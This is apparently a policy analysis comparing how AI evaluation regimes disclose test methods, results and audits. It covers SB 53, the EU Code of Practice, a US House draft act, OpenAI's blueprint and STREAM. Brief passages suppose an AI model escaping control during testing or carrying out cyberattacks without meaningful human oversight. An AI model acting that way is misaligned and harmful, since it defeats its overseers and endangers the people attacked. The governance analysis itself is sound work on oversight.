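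Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks evaluators to go further by repeating each task, reporting how much the results vary, and treating transcripts as essential for judging the safety of agents. Princeton researchers tested 14 models in over 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. In transcripts from a customer service benchmark, the most common violations of the researchers' rules were incorrect charges and refunds, which the final scores did not reveal.

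That is a good argument for letting someone read the transcripts, but not always for publishing them. Transcripts of hacking tests could help attackers, so STREAM's arrangement with a third party is better for those tests.

### California's laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

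These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. By the time they launch a new model, they must also publish a report that summarizes their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but must describe and justify what they removed and keep the original for five years.

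Other information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a theft of model weights that leads to death or injury. If an incident puts people in imminent danger, developers have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. The largest developers also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. The public cannot obtain these reports under California's public records law.

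California's SB 53 lets a developer comply by reporting that outsiders played little or no part in assessing its models. Only the state's attorney general can sue under the law, for up to $1 million per violation. In September 2026, California added a law on independent AI auditors.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. A company can decline to sign it, as Meta did, but remains bound by the Act.

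Under the Code, companies disclose much more to the European AI Office than to the public. They give the office their full safety framework within five business days of confirming it. They must also give it a report on each model by the time they put the model on the market, although they sometimes get 15 more business days if they submit an interim report. This report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable, describes its tests and includes any reports from outside evaluators.

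The Code requires companies to publish only summaries of the framework and the model report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Companies can remove sensitive commercial information from these summaries. The Code also normally requires outside evaluation, except when a model is as safe as one already assessed or the company has searched for qualified evaluators without success.

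Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may therefore know far more about an American model than American customers do.

### The draft Great American AI Act

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* has the most detailed audit provisions. It is a U.S. House discussion draft dated June 2, 2026, by Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and has no legal force.

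Section 111 closely resembles SB 53. Within a year of enactment, developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish a framework. Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million would have to publish a report with each new model that includes each assessment of catastrophic risk and its results. They would also have to report critical safety incidents to the director of CAISI within 15 days. The Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for all these documents, which might prevent the least detailed ones.

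Section 112 would also require each large developer to hire an independent verification organization, a private auditor licensed by CAISI, for an audit within a year and then every six months. The developer would have to show the auditor unredacted records and let it speak to staff. The developer could set narrow limits to protect trade secrets, but the auditor would have to describe any material limit in its report.

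The auditor decides whether the developer has complied with its own framework and whether that framework is good enough. The second judgment improves on the test in the White House Accord, which is whether controls are "operating as intended". But under the draft, a framework is good enough if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that predicted enormous benefits could use them to justify an enormous risk, and the auditor would have no agreed way to measure either.

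The public would see little of the audit results. The audit report goes to CAISI's director, and section 112(o) exempts it from FOIA. Within 30 days, the developer sends the director a summary with the auditor's name and opinion, but it does not have to publish that summary. CAISI would publish only periodic, redacted summaries of findings across audits. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the full reports. Customers might know that every large developer had an auditor without knowing which developers had failed their audits.

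Section 102 of the draft could restrict CAISI further, because it bars the center from publishing company-supplied information without the company's consent. The clause may not cover scores that CAISI produces itself, but a cautious director would probably ask for consent anyway. CAISI tests Chinese open-weight models without help from their developers, so it could keep publishing those reports. The draft might therefore write into law CAISI's current practice of not reporting on American models.

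The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, which a clearinghouse would prevent. CAISI could revoke the license of an auditor that approved inadequate safeguards, even through carelessness. However, people harmed in a catastrophe could sue the auditor only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

Under the draft Act, each violation could be fined up to $1 million, and every day would count as a new violation. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue published a required report 90 days late. California could fine it $1 million if a court treated the delay as a single violation. The maximum under the draft Act would be $90 million. The maximum for a breach of the EU's rules would be $600 million, though regulators would be unlikely to impose it for lateness alone.

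Both sections would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. The first audits would be due after a year and others every six months, allowing about four rounds before expiry.

### OpenAI's blueprint and a reply

OpenAI published its own plan for federal law on June 2, 2026. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) reproduces the plan and comments on it clause by clause.

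OpenAI proposes that Congress adopt the provisions that SB 53 shares with similar laws in New York and Illinois, and override state laws on the same risks. Large developers would publish frameworks and reports, and hire an independent auditor every year. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before release.

Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI could recommend changes but not block a launch. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could launch without penalty. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded. This is more openness than the draft Act requires, since the Act doesn't oblige anyone to publish what the government finds.

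Khan objects that this rule makes the evaluation weakest when CAISI is busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead. She also points out that the company would write its own report and choose the redactions, under headings "broad enough to absorb almost anything". The annual audit would not catch an abuse, because it checks whether the company followed its framework, not whether the report was complete. She proposes defining the report's contents, filing an unredacted copy with a regulator, and appointing someone to settle disputes about redactions. This is probably the most useful proposed fix for the laws described here, since all of them let companies choose the initial redactions.

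She is less convincing on who should do the assessments. She argues that, with only about five frontier developers, government staff could start sooner than a new industry of certified auditors and would be easier to keep independent. Government staff would be independent of the developers, but the reported June instruction to CAISI suggests they might not be independent of the White House. Either group would need a duty to publish its conclusions.

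Khan's strongest warning is that if Congress overrides state laws before the federal system works, neither will apply. The draft Act has this flaw because Section 121 would immediately override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, while developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. The section would not override state laws on what happens after deployment, so courts might have to decide which parts of SB 53 would remain in force.

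### The standards and the six kinds of information

The table compares the standards on the six kinds of information a review can disclose. "Private" means an authority, auditor or other third party receives the information. Under the laws and the blueprint, the company sets most of the criteria itself.

| Standard | Terms of the scheme | Criteria and thresholds | Test methods | Results | Decisions and reasons | Evaluators' identity and interests |
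|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM (voluntary) | Public: time allowed for interpreting results before launch | Public; private if sensitive | Public; private if sensitive | Public; private if sensitive | Public: conclusions about risk, but not the launch decision | Public: graders and human test-takers only |
| AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 and 2026 letter (voluntary) | Public: the evaluator's access and terms | Not a main subject | Public | Public | Public: disagreements about conclusions | Evaluators disclose conflicts |
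| NIST AI 800-2 (voluntary draft) | Not covered | Public: what the test measures | Public | Public, ideally for each task | Not covered | Not covered |
| California's SB 53 and 2026 auditor law (in force; enacted) | Not covered | Public: the company's framework | Public: in outline | Public: summaries. Private: risks from internal use | Public: how the company decides | Public: extent of outsiders' role. The 2026 law concerns auditors |
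| EU Code of Practice (voluntary, backed by binding law) | Not covered | Private in full; public summary if necessary | Private in full; public summary if necessary | Private in full; public summary if necessary | Private in full; public summary if necessary | Private: outside evaluators' reports |
| Draft Great American AI Act (no legal force) | Not covered | Public: the company's framework | Private: the auditor sees the records | Public: the company's results. Private: audit findings | Public: how the company decides | Public: extent of outsiders' role. Private: the auditor's name |
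| OpenAI's blueprint (proposal) | Would be set by statute | Public: the company's framework | Left largely to CAISI | Public: the company's and CAISI's findings | Public: the company's response to CAISI | CAISI certifies private assessors |

The laws could borrow from the column on test methods. SB 53 requires a summary of the results but not the number of attempts or the margin of error, which are among the minimum facts needed to check a result. A legislature could require companies to follow a recognized reporting standard and let experts update it, without writing these details into the statute.

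### If two of them had applied to the August framework

Suppose a developer submits a closed model under the August framework. Officials test its hacking capabilities, find that they exceed the threshold, and agree with the developer to release the model to only 20 trusted partners at first. How much more would outsiders learn under STREAM or the draft Act?

STREAM covers chemical and biological tests, but says it should be fairly straightforward to extend to cybersecurity. This comparison assumes that the government adopts such a version and publishes a report on every model it reviews. The draft Act would apply to the developer as written. In the table, "secret" means the standard gives nobody outside the review a right to the information.

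| Fact about the review | Under STREAM | Under the draft Act |
|---|---|---|
| The framework's seven pages | Secret | Secret |
| The skills officials measured and the attacks they feared | Public | Secret |
| The government's threshold | Third party only, if classified | Secret |
| The number of tasks and attempts, and the state of the safeguards | Public | Secret for the government's tests |
| The tasks | One redacted example public, the rest secret | Secret |
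| The government's score | Public, or third party only if classified | Auditor only, if the developer has it and may share it |
| The developer's own results on catastrophic risk | Outside the government's report | Public, with redactions |
| Why officials wanted a limited release | Secret, apart from their conclusions about risk | Secret |
| The trusted partners' names | Secret | Auditor only, if relevant to the audit |
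| A loss of control over the model during testing | Secret, unless it affected the reported results | CAISI only, within 15 days of the developer's discovery |

STREAM would reveal much more about the test, but its use of a third party is a weakness when the government is the tester. A company can give its secrets to a government institute, but a government needs someone outside its own chain of command. CAISI would be a poor choice, given its reported line to the White House. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would be better if its staff had the right clearances. It could state that officials had fixed the threshold before the test and that the model had exceeded it. The public would then know that officials had followed their rule, without learning the threshold or the model's score.

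The draft Act would reveal more about the developer and almost nothing about the government, which follows from its purpose. Its definition of catastrophic risk also leaves a gap, because it covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A developer might not have to report that criminals could direct its model to break into hospitals, even though that danger is a large part of what Executive Order 14409 is meant to address.

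The Act would help with timing because it treats a model as deployed once a third party can use it for any purpose other than developing or assessing it. Giving the model to 20 trusted partners for defensive work would therefore count as deployment, and the developer's report would be due before they received it. Hospitals and banks outside the group could read the report weeks before the public launch. Attackers could read it too, which is a good reason for the permitted redactions.

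Neither standard would make the framework itself public. Outsiders could still get its definitions, period of access and rules for choosing partners only if officials decided to release them, a court ordered it or a new law required the government to disclose them.

### What disclosure would cost

Revenue thresholds protect most small developers from the laws. Under the draft Act, a company that earned $40 million last year would have no obligations under section 111, even if it had trained an enormous model. One that earned $60 million would have to produce a report with each model, but would not need a framework or an audit. Since the report covers assessments made under a framework, that company might have little to put in it. Yet if it failed to produce the report, the maximum fine would equal a year's revenue after 60 days. Congress could fix this with a short standard form and a lower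 maximum fine.

The requirements become harder to meet when a company grows past $500 million and must suddenly undergo two audits a year. Khan describes audits and evaluations before release as a tollbooth at the entrance to the frontier, and notes that OpenAI's blueprint does not specify who pays for them. The draft Act lets CAISI collect fees from auditors and large developers, and auditors would probably pass theirs on. STREAM is less burdensome. Its creators drafted sample answers and found that many criteria need only a few sentences if the company has already run a rigorous test.

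Any checklist can encourage box-ticking. STREAM is meant to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones, such as whether someone independently reviewed the answer key. A total score can still mislead. A report that satisfies 21 of 22 criteria but omits whether the model's safeguards were on would score 95 percent, even though readers couldn't tell whether the model was unable to help with a weapon or refused to. It is therefore better to check which criteria a report missed before considering its total.

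Laws that hold a company to its own framework encourage another kind of box-ticking, in which companies promise little so that they can easily comply. A cautious company that delivers nine of its ten promised safeguards has broken its framework, while a careless one that promised only three and delivered them has complied. The draft Act's audit of the framework's adequacy would reduce this incentive, but the results would stay private. Publishing just the auditor's overall opinion would let customers tell the two companies apart.

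The risk of lower participation depends on whether companies can refuse. Companies that meet SB 53's definitions cannot opt out of it, and Meta is still subject to the AI Act despite refusing to sign the EU Code. But the US government's reviews are voluntary, so a rule that exposed everything developers submitted could discourage them from taking part. The consent rule in section 102 is meant to prevent this, but it withholds a lot of information from the public. A narrower rule could protect the model, trade secrets and the details of any attack while letting CAISI publish its own conclusion after launch. Some companies might still refuse, but they would know before joining exactly what the public would learn.
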